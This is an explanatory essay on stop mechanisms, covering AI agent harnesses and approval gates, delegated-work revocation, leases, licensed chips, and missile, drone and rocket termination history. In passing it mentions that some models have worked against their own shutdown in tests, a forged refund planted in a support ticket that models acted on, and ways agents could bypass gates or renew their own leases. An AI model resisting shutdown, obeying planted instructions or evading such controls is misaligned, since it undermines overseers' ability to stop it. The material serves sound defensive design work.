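An AI agent's software can also accept a stop order and fail to carry it out. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes three trials of a harness, the program that runs the model and its tools. In each trial, the researchers pressed Ctrl-C during a 30-second command. The harness immediately reported "aborted before completion", but the command ran to the end and made its change. The harness then exited with code 0, which by convention signals success.

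Anyone who read the message would have thought the command had not finished, but a program that checked the exit code would not have detected a stop. One remedy is to end the command's whole process group, though this leaves some work half done. The harness also needs to send the model an accurate report of what happened. In the tests, when a stop closed an open approval request, the harness sent the model a message that the request had been denied and that it should not retry.

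Khan traced similar failures to how programs run slow jobs. A framework often gives these jobs to a worker thread, a part of the program that runs separately. Cancelling the run stops the framework from waiting for the thread's result but may not stop the thread. In all five Python frameworks that Khan tested, an action took effect this way after the framework had reported the cancellation. Tools written to pause and hand back control could be cancelled cleanly in the three Python frameworks where Khan tried them, but the same approach failed in LangGraph's JavaScript version.

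A job can also check whether it has been cancelled. Khan ran two versions of one job in Temporal, a system for long-running software tasks. The version that regularly reported back to Temporal received the cancellation and made no change. The other version made its change after the caller saw that the run was cancelled. So an operator who relies on cancellation has to know how each tool runs, which the stop button doesn't show.

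Timeouts varied more. CrewAI let a late action finish before reporting the timeout, so the caller waited past the deadline. OpenAI's software rejected its built-in timeout for any tool it could not interrupt. This is less convenient for developers, but they learn about the limitation before anyone depends on the timeout.

Khan's tests show which actions take effect before a human responds to an approval request. In 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, all 577 actions in the same step as an approval request took effect during the pause. None of the 363 actions placed after the approval did, nor did any of the 331 on parallel branches in later steps. A developer can therefore avoid much of this problem by placing sensitive actions after the approval.

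The length of the pause made no difference. In one demonstration, a web request reached its destination 512 milliseconds before the scripted refusal.

How often this happened with real models depended on whether they asked for several actions at once. Khan chose three tasks likely to prompt this and ran each model 300 times:

| Model | Runs in which an action bypassed approval | The same runs with an external gate |
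|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 (44%) | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 (19%) | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 (9%) | 0 |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 0 | 0 |

These are older models, and the tasks were not a sample of ordinary use. But every time a model issued the sensitive action alongside others in one turn, the framework let it through. This may become common in work that requires two changes at once, such as deploying a program and notifying customers. On five tasks of this kind, GPT-4o issued both actions in the same turn in all 500 runs.

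Khan found 13 public complaints from users that give some support. They describe actions repeating after a restart, runs continuing after cancellation, or faults in handling several approvals. None described an action taking effect while someone was deciding whether to allow it. Such cases may be rare, or users who refused an action may never have learned that it had already happened.

These software stops share the Snark's weakness. The program that carries out the work also has to stop it, just as the Snark's failing power supply had to connect the emergency battery. A second stop button that calls the same cancellation routine would not help, for the same reason that another ground station did not help in 1956.

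Khan's remedy, SoundGate, is a separate program that every action must pass through before it affects anything outside. It holds an action until someone approves or refuses it, blocks it if refused, prevents a restart from repeating it, and blocks further actions once the run has been cancelled. None of the 1,200 runs in the table got an action past it. In customer-service tests, it added about a millisecond to each change and blocked no legitimate changes.

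The gate also worked when an attacker had planted the instruction. Khan put a forged refund request in a support ticket and ran four models 100 times each. In 121 runs, a model requested the refund alongside other actions. The framework paid the refund during the approval pause in all 121 of those runs without the gate, and in none with it.

SoundGate works only if every agent action with an outside effect goes through it. If a developer adds a payment tool and forgets to connect it to the gate, the agent can make payments that the gate can't block. Khan uses operating system controls to block network traffic that bypasses the gate, but an agent's tools may also act through shared files or other programs on the same machine, and those routes need their own controls.

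A halt sent to the model as a message is weaker still, because the model has to read it, understand it and comply. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) describes a test of this. An agent runs a routine health check on a server, and after its first or second command it receives a halt, either in the command's output or as a message in the conversation. It counts as stopped only if it issues no further commands. The researchers record acknowledgement separately, since an agent could acknowledge the halt and carry on.

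A message telling the model to stop is useful for an orderly finish, because the model can explain what it has left undone. It should not be the only way to stop the model, which may be confused, may be following an attacker's instructions, or may work against its own shutdown, as some models have done in tests.

### Revocation after an agent has delegated work

An external gate run by one company cannot control what happens on another company's servers. In a September 2026 paper, Zhu and Wang propose that each service receiving work from an agent check whether authority for that work has been withdrawn, and they explain how to do it.

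Suppose a company gives its purchasing agent permission number 7, and the agent passes work to a travel site and a supplier. To stop the agent, the company retires number 7 in a central record. After that, nobody can issue or extend credentials under it. But credentials already in use still carry the number, and the travel site may not have received notice that it was retired.

Each service therefore sets up what Zhu and Wang call a fence, a point in its own log after which it refuses any action that relies on number 7. The service has to check at the last moment when it can still stop the action. If the travel site checks permission only when a job joins its queue, the job can wait there through the shutdown and buy the ticket afterwards.

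Some actions will get through between the central cut-off and a service's fence. The procedure allows this, but the service must produce a signed receipt showing that it accepted each one before the fence. The service determines the order of events from its own log, because the numbering in two companies' logs can't be compared directly. A purchase accepted in that interval still stands, and the company has to cancel it in the ordinary way.

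Messages in transit cause another difficulty. The travel site might report that it has nothing left to send just before it sends a request, and the supplier might report that nothing has arrived just before it receives that request. Both reports would be true when made, but the work would still be going on. Zhu and Wang give every handoff a unique number and require the accounts to balance:

handoffs sent = handoffs accepted + handoffs refused at a fence + handoffs expired

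If the agent sent 12 handoffs before the cut-off, and the services can show that they accepted nine and refused two, one is missing. The result is "not stopped", even if every service reports an empty queue. The check matches each handoff's number as well as the totals, so a duplicate cannot be counted in place of a missing handoff.

A worker that also serves another owner may continue only if it switches to permission that doesn't depend on number 7. The service must check the new permission and switch to it in one recorded step, without changing the job. Otherwise, the first owner's cancelled purchase could continue under the second owner's name.

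The evidence for the procedure is still limited. Its software gave the expected result in all 17 test cases, and a separately written checker rejected all 44 deliberately altered records. In two of the cases, the fence held after a restart and against an outdated process that was still running. But the tests involved no outside providers. The mathematical proofs also assume that the company has listed every service the agent can reach, which may be the hardest part in practice.

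If an outside service offers no fence, no expiry and no way to check pending work, the company can never confirm that the service has stopped. The company can avoid such services for sensitive tasks, or make the agent route its requests through a gateway that the company controls. The gateway can block new requests, but it can't withdraw one that the service has already accepted.

Revocation can also depend on the same system as the agent. If the agent's server also runs the program that sends out revocations, a crash or an intruder on that server can stop both the agent and the revocations. The company can look for such faults by rehearsing a shutdown with something already broken. For example, it might freeze the agent's program or cut its network connection, send the stop order by the backup route, and check whether a test payment the agent had already scheduled still reaches the bank.

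## What a system does when the signal stops

A stop order can fail to arrive, so designers have to choose what a system does when it receives no signal. It can carry on, stop where it is, or go back. The choice is awkward because silence could mean that the radio is broken, that an enemy is jamming it, or that the controller wants the system to stop.

### Bombers that turned back without an order

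By 1958 the US Air Force feared that a surprise attack would destroy its bombers on the ground while leaders were still deciding whether the warning was real. It wanted to launch them at the first alarm without starting a war by accident. Its solution, known as "Fail Safe" and later as positive control, was to give each crew, before take-off, a point on its route where it had to turn back unless it had received a "go" word. According to the Air Force's *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*, the chief of staff told the Strategic Air Command on 1 March 1958 to launch its alert bombers this way automatically in a defence emergency.

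The point where the bombers turned back changed with every mission, according to a magazine report from the period, Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent*. A crew that received an order to go on still had to check it with its base. The bombers therefore went home if the order was lost, and a forged order had to get past several checks.

The drawback was that some bombers would also turn back in a real war. In tests the "go" word reached 95 per cent of aircraft, so about 5 per cent would have gone home. An enemy who jammed the radio or destroyed the transmitters could have raised that number. The Air Force expected better equipment to bring the success rate close to 100 per cent.

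The memo also went too far in claiming that launching on a false alarm would not carry "the slightest risk". Soviet radar operators could not have known that approaching bombers were about to turn round. Flying with nuclear weapons is also dangerous. B-52s on later airborne patrols crashed in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968, and both crashes scattered plutonium.

### An anti-aircraft missile that destroyed itself

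The Nike I, later called the Ajax, guarded American cities against bombers in the 1950s. A ground radar steered it throughout its flight, and if the missile lost contact it blew itself up. *Nike I Systems, Nike I Missile Guidance Unit* (Department of the Army, 1956) explains that an uncontrolled missile could come down on populated areas.

The radar sent the missile about 2,000 pairs of pulses a second. Each pair that the missile decoded topped up a capacitor, a small store of electric charge, and this charge held an electronic switch open. If the pulses fell below 200 a second, the capacitor began to drain. Within two to seven seconds the switch closed, and a second capacitor discharged through the warheads' detonator. If the radar regained contact with the missile before the switch closed, the circuit reset.

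The second capacitor charged early, and a one-way component kept that charge from leaking back into the power supply, so the circuit could fire even after the supply failed. The Snark that flew off towards Brazil later the same year had no such protection.

Before launch the missile received no pulses, so the same circuit would have set off the warheads on the ground. The Army therefore kept the detonator disconnected until a four-second timer, which started shortly after launch, ran out.

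Even a self-destruct that works can cause harm. At roughly 700 metres a second, a Nike I could fly between 1.4 and 4.9 kilometres after losing contact before it destroyed itself, and the pieces then fell on whatever was below. In December 1998 a South Korean unit accidentally launched a Nike Hercules, the successor to the Nike I. It exploded over the city of Incheon, and its debris injured people.

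An enemy could also have used the self-destruct as a defence. General Power had worried that spies would steal a destruct code, but a missile that destroyed itself by default when it lost the signal could be triggered without one. A bomber could have destroyed the missile chasing it by drowning out the radar's pulses for seven seconds, though this would have been hard because a tracking radar concentrates its power on the missile.

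The circuit also checked only that pulses were arriving. If a faulty radar had steered the missile towards a town, the radar's pulses would have kept the self-destruct from firing.

The Hercules missile destroyed itself after about two seconds without guidance, according to the Nike Historical Society's *Hercules Missile FUNCTIONAL DISCRIPTION*. The Army could also fire it at targets on the ground. In that role, a radar command switched off the self-destruct and armed a fuze that set off the warhead at a chosen height. After that, losing contact no longer stopped the missile. The two defaults probably differed because a stray missile was the main danger over friendly cities, while over enemy territory the Army cared more about reaching the target.

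A ballistic missile always continues, because it steers by its own instruments while the engines burn, and then its warhead falls along a path set by its speed and gravity. Neither a jammer nor the people who launched it can turn it back. The Air Force used this in its memo to argue for the bombers. It expected early-warning radars to show false targets, and said the United States would not want to answer a doubtful alarm with missiles that "could not be turned back".

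### Drones that did not go home

Returning to base lets the owner recover the aircraft without blowing anything up, but the aircraft has to complete a whole flight by itself when something has already gone wrong.

On 2 August 2010 a US Navy MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, lost contact with its operators about 75 minutes after taking off from Patuxent River in Maryland. It was programmed to return to base if this happened, but it flew north-west into the restricted airspace around Washington. FlightGlobal (2010) reported that the operator regained control by switching to another ground station, and that the Navy blamed a software anomaly.

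According to The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010), the likely cause was that a command reached the helicopter just as it was about to start its lost-link routine. The command cancelled the routine but left the helicopter on its old course, which it followed for 23 miles before the operators recovered it. Testers who switched off the radio and waited would probably not have found this fault, because it appears only if the link returns briefly just as the routine is about to start. The Fire Scout did automatically signal that it had lost contact, which helped air traffic controllers keep other aircraft clear.

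The previous year, on 13 September 2009, U.S. Air Force controllers lost control of an MQ-9 Reaper drone on a combat mission over Afghanistan, and it stayed on a course that would have taken it out of the country. The Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan* says only that a manned aircraft "took proactive measures" to bring it down. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010) gives more detail, drawn from military documents later published by WikiLeaks. The drone was heading for Tajikistan. After repeated attempts to regain control failed, an Air Force F-15E fighter hit its engine with a missile. The controller then regained the link at the last minute and steered the damaged drone into a mountainside.

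The F-15E hit its target, unlike the interceptors over Palmdale, but few owners of a lost drone have an armed fighter within reach.

Other drones have vanished. An MQ-1B Predator lost contact on 13 May 2009 and did not return, and investigators found no crash site, according to Air Combat Command's *Officials release MQ-1B Predator accident report* (2009).

If an aircraft is set to return home when it loses contact, an enemy can jam the link to trigger the return, then feed the aircraft false satellite-navigation signals so that it lands in the wrong place. An Iranian engineer said Iran had captured an American RQ-170 drone this way in December 2011. American officials disputed this, and the cause of the loss remains unproven, but any aircraft that relies on unprotected satellite navigation to get home has this weakness.

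### How long to wait before stopping

A system that stops at the first missed signal will stop too often, while one that waits too long gives little protection. To model this trade-off, suppose a controller sends a renewal every *T* seconds, and the system stops after missing *k* renewals in a row.

The worst case begins when control is lost just after a renewal. The system then misses the next *k*. It can't be sure that the last of these is lost and not merely late until another interval has passed, so the longest uncontrolled run is about:

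(*k* + 1) × *T*

A system that needs a renewal every 60 seconds and stops after three misses can run for four minutes (4 × 60 = 240 seconds) after renewals stop. If the controller renews automatically and nobody notices a fault for an hour, the system runs for an hour and four minutes after the fault begins.

Waiting for several misses prevents false stops. If each renewal has a probability *q* of getting lost, and the losses are independent, the chance that a given run of *k* renewals all fail is *q* to the power of *k*. When one renewal in a hundred gets lost, this gives:

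0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

A run of losses can begin in any of the 525,600 minutes in a year, so with a one-in-a-million chance each minute, the system would stop by mistake about once every two years. An operator with 1,000 such systems would see more than one false stop a day.

| Missed renewals before a stop | Longest uncontrolled run | False stops per system per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 minutes | about 5,200 |
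| 2 | 3 minutes | about 52 |
| 3 | 4 minutes | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 5 minutes | about 0.005 |

Real losses are seldom independent, because a cut cable or a crashed server blocks every renewal until someone repairs it. These figures, in which one extra minute of risk almost eliminates false stops, therefore overstate the benefit of allowing a fourth miss.

Suppose the link still loses one renewal in a hundred, but after each loss the next renewal has a 90 per cent chance of failing too. The 5,256 losses in a year now come in about 526 outages that last ten minutes on average. An outage stops the system if the second and third renewals also fail, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of the time. The system therefore makes about 426 false stops a year, some 800 times as many as the estimate that assumed independent losses.

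Waiting for more missed renewals no longer helps much. If the system stopped after ten misses, it would still stop by mistake about 200 times a year, and it could run uncontrolled for 11 minutes. If silence is the only stop signal, no setting can both keep the system running through an hour's outage and stop a runaway system within the hour. A working stop order avoids this problem while the link is up, so a designer can use the order to stop the system quickly and keep the renewal as a backup.

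When many systems get their renewals from one server, they all stop together if it fails. The estimate that assumes independent failures is also misleading here, because it predicts that a thousand agents will stop at scattered times through the year, which an operator can cope with.

### Leases and heartbeats for AI agents

Many AI agents keep working by default when they lose contact with the user. This is convenient, because a user can start a coding agent on a provider's servers, close the laptop and find the work finished in the morning.

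A lease reverses the default, since it is permission to operate that expires unless someone renews it. The most common form is a short-lived credential. Cloud providers issue keys that work for an hour or less, and services refuse requests made with an expired key. Revoking an ordinary key requires a message to reach every service that accepts it, whereas a lease expires even if no message arrives. Neither revocation nor expiry stops work that a service has already accepted.

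A heartbeat check is a regular signal between an agent and its supervisor. The program that runs the agent can pause it when the supervisor's signal stops, or the supervisor can cut off the agent's access when the agent's signal stops. Like the Nike circuit, a simple heartbeat shows only that something is still sending. A supervisor that has partly crashed may keep sending the signal automatically while nobody is checking the agent's work. Each new signal from the supervisor should therefore depend on a test that a broken supervisor would fail, such as a fresh review of the agent's recent actions.

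Renewal, like a spending cap, has to be outside the agent's control. Otherwise the agent can keep renewing its own lease for as long as it runs. The Fire Scout's fault suggests also testing what happens when the operator sends a late renewal just as the program begins to shut the agent down. The program should finish the shutdown and require a new start, because cancelling partway through might leave some of the agent's tools running.

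*Resourced Authority* (2026) proposes a signed licence for each deployed agent that names the model, a budget, a time window and the rules the agent must follow. A chip enforces the budget, so the licence must state it in units the chip can measure, such as computing operations, running time or the number of tool calls. The chip cannot judge whether the agent did harm, so people do that elsewhere and decide whether to sign the next licence. The scheme therefore depends on trust in whoever holds the signing key.

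An agent could also have a return default. When its lease runs out, the program could undo the unfinished batch of work, hand the task to a person and close the agent's accounts. As with drones, returning takes more time than simply stopping and requires more parts to be working, and some actions can't be undone. A sensible program would try to return for a fixed period, then stop even if it hadn't finished.

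### Chips that need a renewed licence

The same idea can apply to hardware. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington research institute CNAS, brought it into the policy debate. It proposed a security module on every high-performance data-centre chip, which would block the chip unless it had a current operating licence, renewed periodically by the manufacturer or a regulator. The main aim was to counter smuggling, since a chip found with a forbidden owner would not have its licence renewed.

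CNAS noted that many chips already contain the necessary parts. iPhones use such features to block unauthorised apps, and some companies sell hardware that needs an operating licence. But these products are not designed to withstand a well-funded attacker who can work on the chip in a laboratory. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to make the protection strong enough.

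*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a tougher design, in which a chip stops unless it keeps receiving permission to run. The paper explains that the chip must work this way because no "off" signal will reliably reach it if its owner hides it in an unknown building, shields it from radio and keeps it off the internet.

In this design, thousands of small security blocks sit throughout the chip, each controlling an essential part of the chip's work. A block generates a random number and sends it to the licensing authority, which signs it with a secret key and returns it as a licence. The block checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its allowance, which falls by one with every operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops working. Nobody can reuse an old licence, because each one fits only one random number. Setting back a clock doesn't help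 the owner either, because the allowance counts operations.

Each block needs about 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on Nvidia's H100. To run the chip without a licence, a thief would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them.

A chip could slow down by default instead of stopping. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a scheme from the research organisation RAND in which a chip without a licence falls to 1 per cent of its normal performance. A job that took an hour would take about four days. This would cripple a large AI system but might let its owner save data and shut down properly. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) also argues for slowing chips down, because a complete shutdown disrupts other work on the same machines.

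A chip licence can't single out a runaway agent, because a licensed chip runs safe and dangerous agents alike. Petrie suggests that later versions of the licence could permit only particular models. Chips sold before any scheme begins would also remain outside it for years (*The Open-Weight Paradox*, 2026).

### What exists in 2026

No law requires AI chips to stop working without a licence. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* notes that enforcement methods remain largely policy proposals, which engineers have yet to turn into designs they could build. Companies have deployed monitoring instead. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software, according to Martin (2026) in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*.

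Congress has been moving the same way. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act on 26 March, and its *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) presents the bill as a measure against smuggling. In June, Representative Bill Huizenga offered a version for the annual defence bill. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would make exporters use some means of checking whether chips have been illegally diverted. But Huizenga specified that nothing in it directs the government to require "a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", and it would not apply to chips inside the United States.

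On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott backed adding the chip measures to the defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval the sponsors needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), but Congress had not yet passed the bill.

Representative Bill Foster plans a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced chips, with a check before a chip could connect. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview he gave to MIT Technology Review, also reports his claim that Nvidia staff privately told him "of course we can do this" about tracking chips. Tracking is much easier, though, than making a licence that a determined owner can't bypass.

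### Outages, hospitals and the power to withhold a licence

The case for a lease is strongest where a false stop does little harm and a runaway system could do great damage, as with an agent that searches for security flaws in other companies' software. The decision is harder for an agent that manages drug orders in a hospital, where a false stop could harm patients as surely as a runaway agent could.

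Large outages do happen. Newsroom America reported that in November 2026 a Microsoft failure disrupted Outlook, Teams and Copilot worldwide, and that traders went back to phone and fax. If those services had also renewed chip licences, the failure could have spread to every customer whose licence was about to expire.

Petrie's answer is to make licences valid for days, with satellite links or even a courier carrying a storage device as a backup. This protects users during an outage but slows shutdown, as the renewal model predicts, because a thief could also keep using a stolen chip for three days on a three-day licence. Each block's allowance also returns to zero when the chip loses power. After a blackout that brought down the network too, a hospital could have electricity again and still be waiting for permission to use its own machines.

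Losing the signing keys would be worse. Petrie notes that an attacker who destroyed every copy would permanently disable the chips, while one who stole a key could issue unlimited licences. He would keep backup copies in several places to guard against loss. His precautions against theft are much like Frankel's, with several independent parties approving each licence and different keys for different batches of chips.

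Shared approval also limits the power that leases give any one government or company over users. That power may be the most serious objection to leases. The US government had to send Anthropic a letter to cut off Fable 5 in June 2026, but a licensing authority could cut off a customer by doing nothing, and might blame a technical delay. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would let an international council disable chips remotely if it could not verify that their owners were complying. That would give the council power over part of the economy of any country that relied on those chips.

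A dispute over a military satellite network gives some idea of this dependence. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, says SpaceX has restricted his country's Starshield service and hampered its drone defences, while SpaceX denies throttling the service. Requiring three of five independent bodies to sign each licence would make such restrictions harder, since one hostile body could not block a renewal. A renewal would still fail if any three refused to sign or were cut off by an outage.

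Hospitals and utilities need a default that fits their work. When a lease expires, a hospital's agent could immediately lose the power to change drug orders but still display records for several days. Infusion pumps would continue at their last settings while an alarm called a nurse. A power company could hand control to its staff and simpler automatic equipment, provided the staff still practised running the grid by hand.

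That preparation also makes it easier to shut a system down deliberately. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) warns that an emergency shutdown of digital systems could break supply chains, and that cutting power could disable life support. He argues that officials who expect such harm will hesitate to order a shutdown, but will be more willing if they know essential services can cope. A hospital that rehearses a day without its AI system therefore prepares for an ordinary outage and also removes a reason to leave a dangerous system on.

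## Who decides to terminate, and how quickly

An officer with a working destruct link still has to decide when to use it, sometimes within seconds and with a town in the rocket's path. Launch ranges now make most of that decision before the flight by writing down the exact conditions for terminating the flight. In May 1947, when two rockets from the White Sands Proving Ground in New Mexico landed near towns within two weeks of each other, the people watching had to make much more of the decision during the flight.

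### The rocket that landed near Juárez

On 15 May 1947, a German V-2 rocket that the US Army was testing came down at 3,500 miles an hour about three miles from Alamogordo, a town of 5,000. One woman called the Army and told it to "get that thing out of my backyard", according to Time's *Safety Man*. The test range was 90 miles long but only 35 wide, so a rocket at that speed could cross its width in 36 seconds.

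On the evening of 29 May the Army launched a modified V-2 called Hermes II, the first test vehicle for a planned ramjet missile. It tilted south towards El Paso, Texas, instead of north up the range, because someone had wired its guidance system backwards, according to White Eagle Aerospace's *The Hermes II Incident*. It crossed the Mexican border and came down four miles from the centre of Ciudad Juárez, a city of nearly 49,000. At the speed of the Alamogordo rocket, it would have covered that distance in about four seconds. NASA records no damage or injuries.

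The range safety officer had "both the authority and responsibility" to end the flight, according to White Eagle Aerospace, but he didn't. The aviation writer Swopes says that he "was prevented" from doing so. Ernst Steinhoff, a German rocket engineer working for the Army, is usually blamed for stopping him, but accounts differ about his motive. Some say he wanted to save the test, while others say he had judged that the missile would clear both cities and that cutting the engine would drop it on one of them with fuel still in its tanks. Neither explanation is certain, because the accounts are largely second-hand.

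If the second version is right, Steinhoff may have made a good decision, since the missile did clear both cities. But he would have made it by eye, in seconds, overriding the officer in charge. That officer was probably new to the job. *Time* traces the post of flight safety officer at White Sands to the Alamogordo landing, so whoever held it on 29 May would have done so for two weeks at most.

The Army later improved the equipment. By 1954 its Hermes A3B missiles carried a receiver that could stop the engine and cut power to the fins on command, according to the White Sands Missile Range Museum's *The V-2 Program* (2020). But a better receiver would not have settled the 1947 argument, which was about whether people there should use the receiver they had.

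### Lines drawn before launch

Range planners start with the places they have to protect, such as towns and busy islands. They simulate many failures and work out where the wreckage would land, allowing for wind and the force of the explosion. Then they draw destruct lines some distance outside the protected places. During the flight, a display shows the predicted impact point, which is where the rocket would come down if its engines stopped at that moment. If this point crosses a destruct line, the officer ends the flight.

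The FAA's *Flight Abort Rule Development* (2021), guidance from the agency that licenses American commercial launches, lists limits on altitude, direction and angle of climb as well as position. It also includes the skyscreen, a frame through which an observer watches the rocket just after lift-off, when it is still too low for some radars to track well. The observer reports the rocket if it strays outside the frame.

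Many rockets must cross land to reach orbit, so a destruct line can't surround every inhabited place. A launch from Florida may pass over Africa, and with a line along the African coast, every healthy rocket that reached it would be destroyed. Planners therefore use what the FAA calls a conditional limit, which a vehicle may cross unless one of its critical measurements is wrong. A rocket at its expected speed may fly on over Africa, but one that has lost an engine and might run out of fuel halfway across has to come down in the Atlantic.

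American rules don't require a termination system on every rocket. According to the FAA, an operator can satisfy the rule on catastrophic accidents without one by showing that the vehicle is reliable enough or that a failure would do little enough harm. Otherwise, the operator must be able to end the flight.

The rules also restrict termination. One heading in the FAA's guidance reads "Abort Should Never Increase Risk". If a failing rocket is already above a town, blowing it up may scatter burning pieces over the streets, while ten more seconds of flight might carry it out to sea. Steinhoff is said to have reasoned much like this at White Sands. Today planners do the calculation by computer months ahead, so the officer doesn't have to argue about it during the flight.

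### Counting the seconds

A termination protects people only if it happens soon enough:

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time until people are in danger

The time available to destroy a rocket ends before anything hits the ground, at the last moment when destroying it would still keep the wreckage away from people. When planners estimate the time needed, the FAA tells them to count delays in the hardware, software and communications, as well as the time the safety officer takes to decide.

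Suppose a steering fault sends the predicted impact point towards a coastal town at 1.5 kilometres a second, and the wreckage could scatter up to 4 kilometres from that point. The radar and software need 1.5 seconds to show that the point has crossed the destruct line. The officer takes 4 seconds to recognise the problem and press the button, and the signal and charges take another half a second:

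1.5 + 4 + 0.5 = 6 seconds

If planners have drawn the line 10 kilometres from the town, the point needs only 4 seconds after crossing it to travel 6 kilometres, and the town is then within the 4-kilometre scatter. An officer who takes 6 seconds to act is 2 seconds too late, even without making a mistake. The line has to be at least 13 kilometres from the town, because the point travels 9 kilometres in those 6 seconds and the scatter adds another 4.

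Moving the line outwards gives the rocket less room to stray, so the officer will sometimes destroy one that would have corrected its course.

When tracking fails, the officer can't tell whether the rocket has crossed a safety limit. Planners therefore calculate in advance, for each moment of the flight, how long a rocket on its last known course would take to endanger people if it immediately made the most dangerous turn it could. If that time is 12 seconds and termination takes 2, the officer can wait 10 seconds for tracking to return. If it doesn't, the officer ends the flight, even if the rocket is probably fine.

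### Rocket Lab's first Electron

Safety officers applied this rule to the first flight of Electron, a small rocket built by Rocket Lab, on 25 May 2017. The rocket had left New Zealand's Mahia Peninsula four minutes earlier and climbed to about 224 kilometres when the officers lost reliable data on its position. They terminated the flight when the time allowed ran out.

Rocket Lab published its findings that August. Electron had been on course throughout. A contractor had left error correction switched off in the ground equipment that turned the rocket's radio signals into position data for the safety officers, so they received corrupted data. Rocket Lab's own receivers had picked up the same transmissions without trouble. The company's founder, Peter Beck, blamed the loss on what was in effect one wrongly ticked box. The next Electron reached orbit in January 2018.

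The officers followed their rules correctly. They could have saved the rocket if they had accepted Rocket Lab's data in place of their own, but Rocket Lab badly wanted the flight to continue. A range that lets the launch company supply the evidence in the last few seconds gives the company much of the decision. The better remedy is to test the officers' equipment as strictly as the rocket, since a wrong setting in either can end the mission.

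### Rockets that end their own flights

An autonomous termination system applies the officer's rules on board the rocket. Before launch, engineers load it with the destruct lines, the conditional limits and the time the rocket may fly without good position data. In flight, satellite-navigation receivers and motion sensors measure the rocket's position and speed. Duplicate processors check these measurements against the rules many times a second and terminate the flight if the rocket breaks one.

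The main gain from automatic termination is time. The Air Force calculated that human intervention takes three and a half seconds longer, according to The National Interest's *The U.S. Navy Wants Nuclear Missiles That Self-Destruct Themselves*. In the example of the coastal town, automation would cut the total from 6 seconds to 2.5. The predicted impact point would travel 3.75 kilometres in those 2.5 seconds, so planners could draw the line 7.75 kilometres from the town instead of 13. A rocket that drifted briefly off course would have another 5.25 kilometres to recover.

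The range also needs fewer radars and transmitters, and the system keeps working beyond the horizon or after the radio fails. The officers no longer have an unpleasant duty. Before a Space Shuttle launch, astronauts used to visit the people who might have to destroy the vehicle and show them pictures of the astronauts' children.

Under the flight abort rules in Title 14 of the US Code of Federal Regulations (2021, section 450.108), the safety system a rocket needs depends on the harm a failure could do. Planners estimate the average number of casualties each reasonably foreseeable failure would cause if it happened. If any estimate is above 0.01, or one casualty in every hundred such failures, the rocket needs a highly reliable flight safety system (section 450.145). If the highest estimate is between 0.001 and 0.01, a less demanding standard applies.

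A highly reliable system has to meet the same 999-in-1,000 reliability standard as command destruct. The equipment on board and on the ground must each meet it. If both just meet the standard, the chance that both work is 0.999 × 0.999, or about 0.998. An autonomous rocket doesn't depend on the ground equipment during flight. RCC 319, the standard that American test ranges share, also calls for duplicate parts so that no single fault can block a termination.

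These figures measure whether the equipment will carry out its rules, not whether the rules are right. People write the software and choose the limits, so Brigadier General Wayne Monteith, who commanded the Air Force's launch wing in Florida, was wrong to argue in 2017 that an individual might make a mistake but "Software's not going to". In March 2024 the Japanese company Space One lost its first Kairos rocket five seconds after lift-off, when the autonomous system detected that it was climbing too slowly and destroyed it just above the pad. The company's investigation found nothing wrong with the motor. Engineers had predicted slightly more thrust than the motor normally gave, and had based the limits on that prediction.

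SpaceX's Falcon 9 began relying on an autonomous flight termination system in February 2017, and Electron followed in December 2019. Most American orbital launches now use such a system, since Falcon 9 alone accounted for most of them in 2025, with more than 160 flights. NASA's much larger Moon rocket, the SLS, still carried receivers for an officer's termination command on its first flight in 2022.

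The US Navy has looked for a version to use in test firings of its submarine missiles. These firings are harder to protect because the launch point moves and the missile can't receive satellite navigation signals until it breaks the surface. The Navy also asked what would happen if someone jammed or faked those signals. An enemy would have little reason to destroy a test missile, but General Power's objection would apply again if an armed missile had the same weakness.

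### Debris from a correct termination

On 16 January 2025 SpaceX lost contact with the upper stage of its seventh Starship test flight after a fire broke out near the engines. The vehicle broke up about three minutes later. SpaceX concluded that the autonomous flight termination system had triggered as designed, although nobody on the ground could still monitor the vehicle.

The pieces fell around the Turks and Caicos Islands, where residents found fragments on beaches and reported minor damage to one car. The danger to aircraft was more serious. Controllers closed the airspace under the debris, and some flights had to circle or turn back. The Wall Street Journal later reported, based on FAA documents, that three aircraft with about 450 people on board had been at greater risk than the public knew, and that their crews had declared fuel emergencies. When SpaceX lost the next Starship on 6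 March, the FAA counted about 240 disrupted flights.

The termination in January was probably the right decision. The stage was going to fall anyway, and if left intact it would have brought its remaining fuel down. But breaking it up turned one large hazard into thousands of small ones, spread over a long strip of sky. The officers who used to make this decision could check the air traffic first. An autonomous system uses only what its designers loaded, so someone has to clear the aircraft beforehand or warn them within minutes.

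### Eight weeks of warnings at OpenAI

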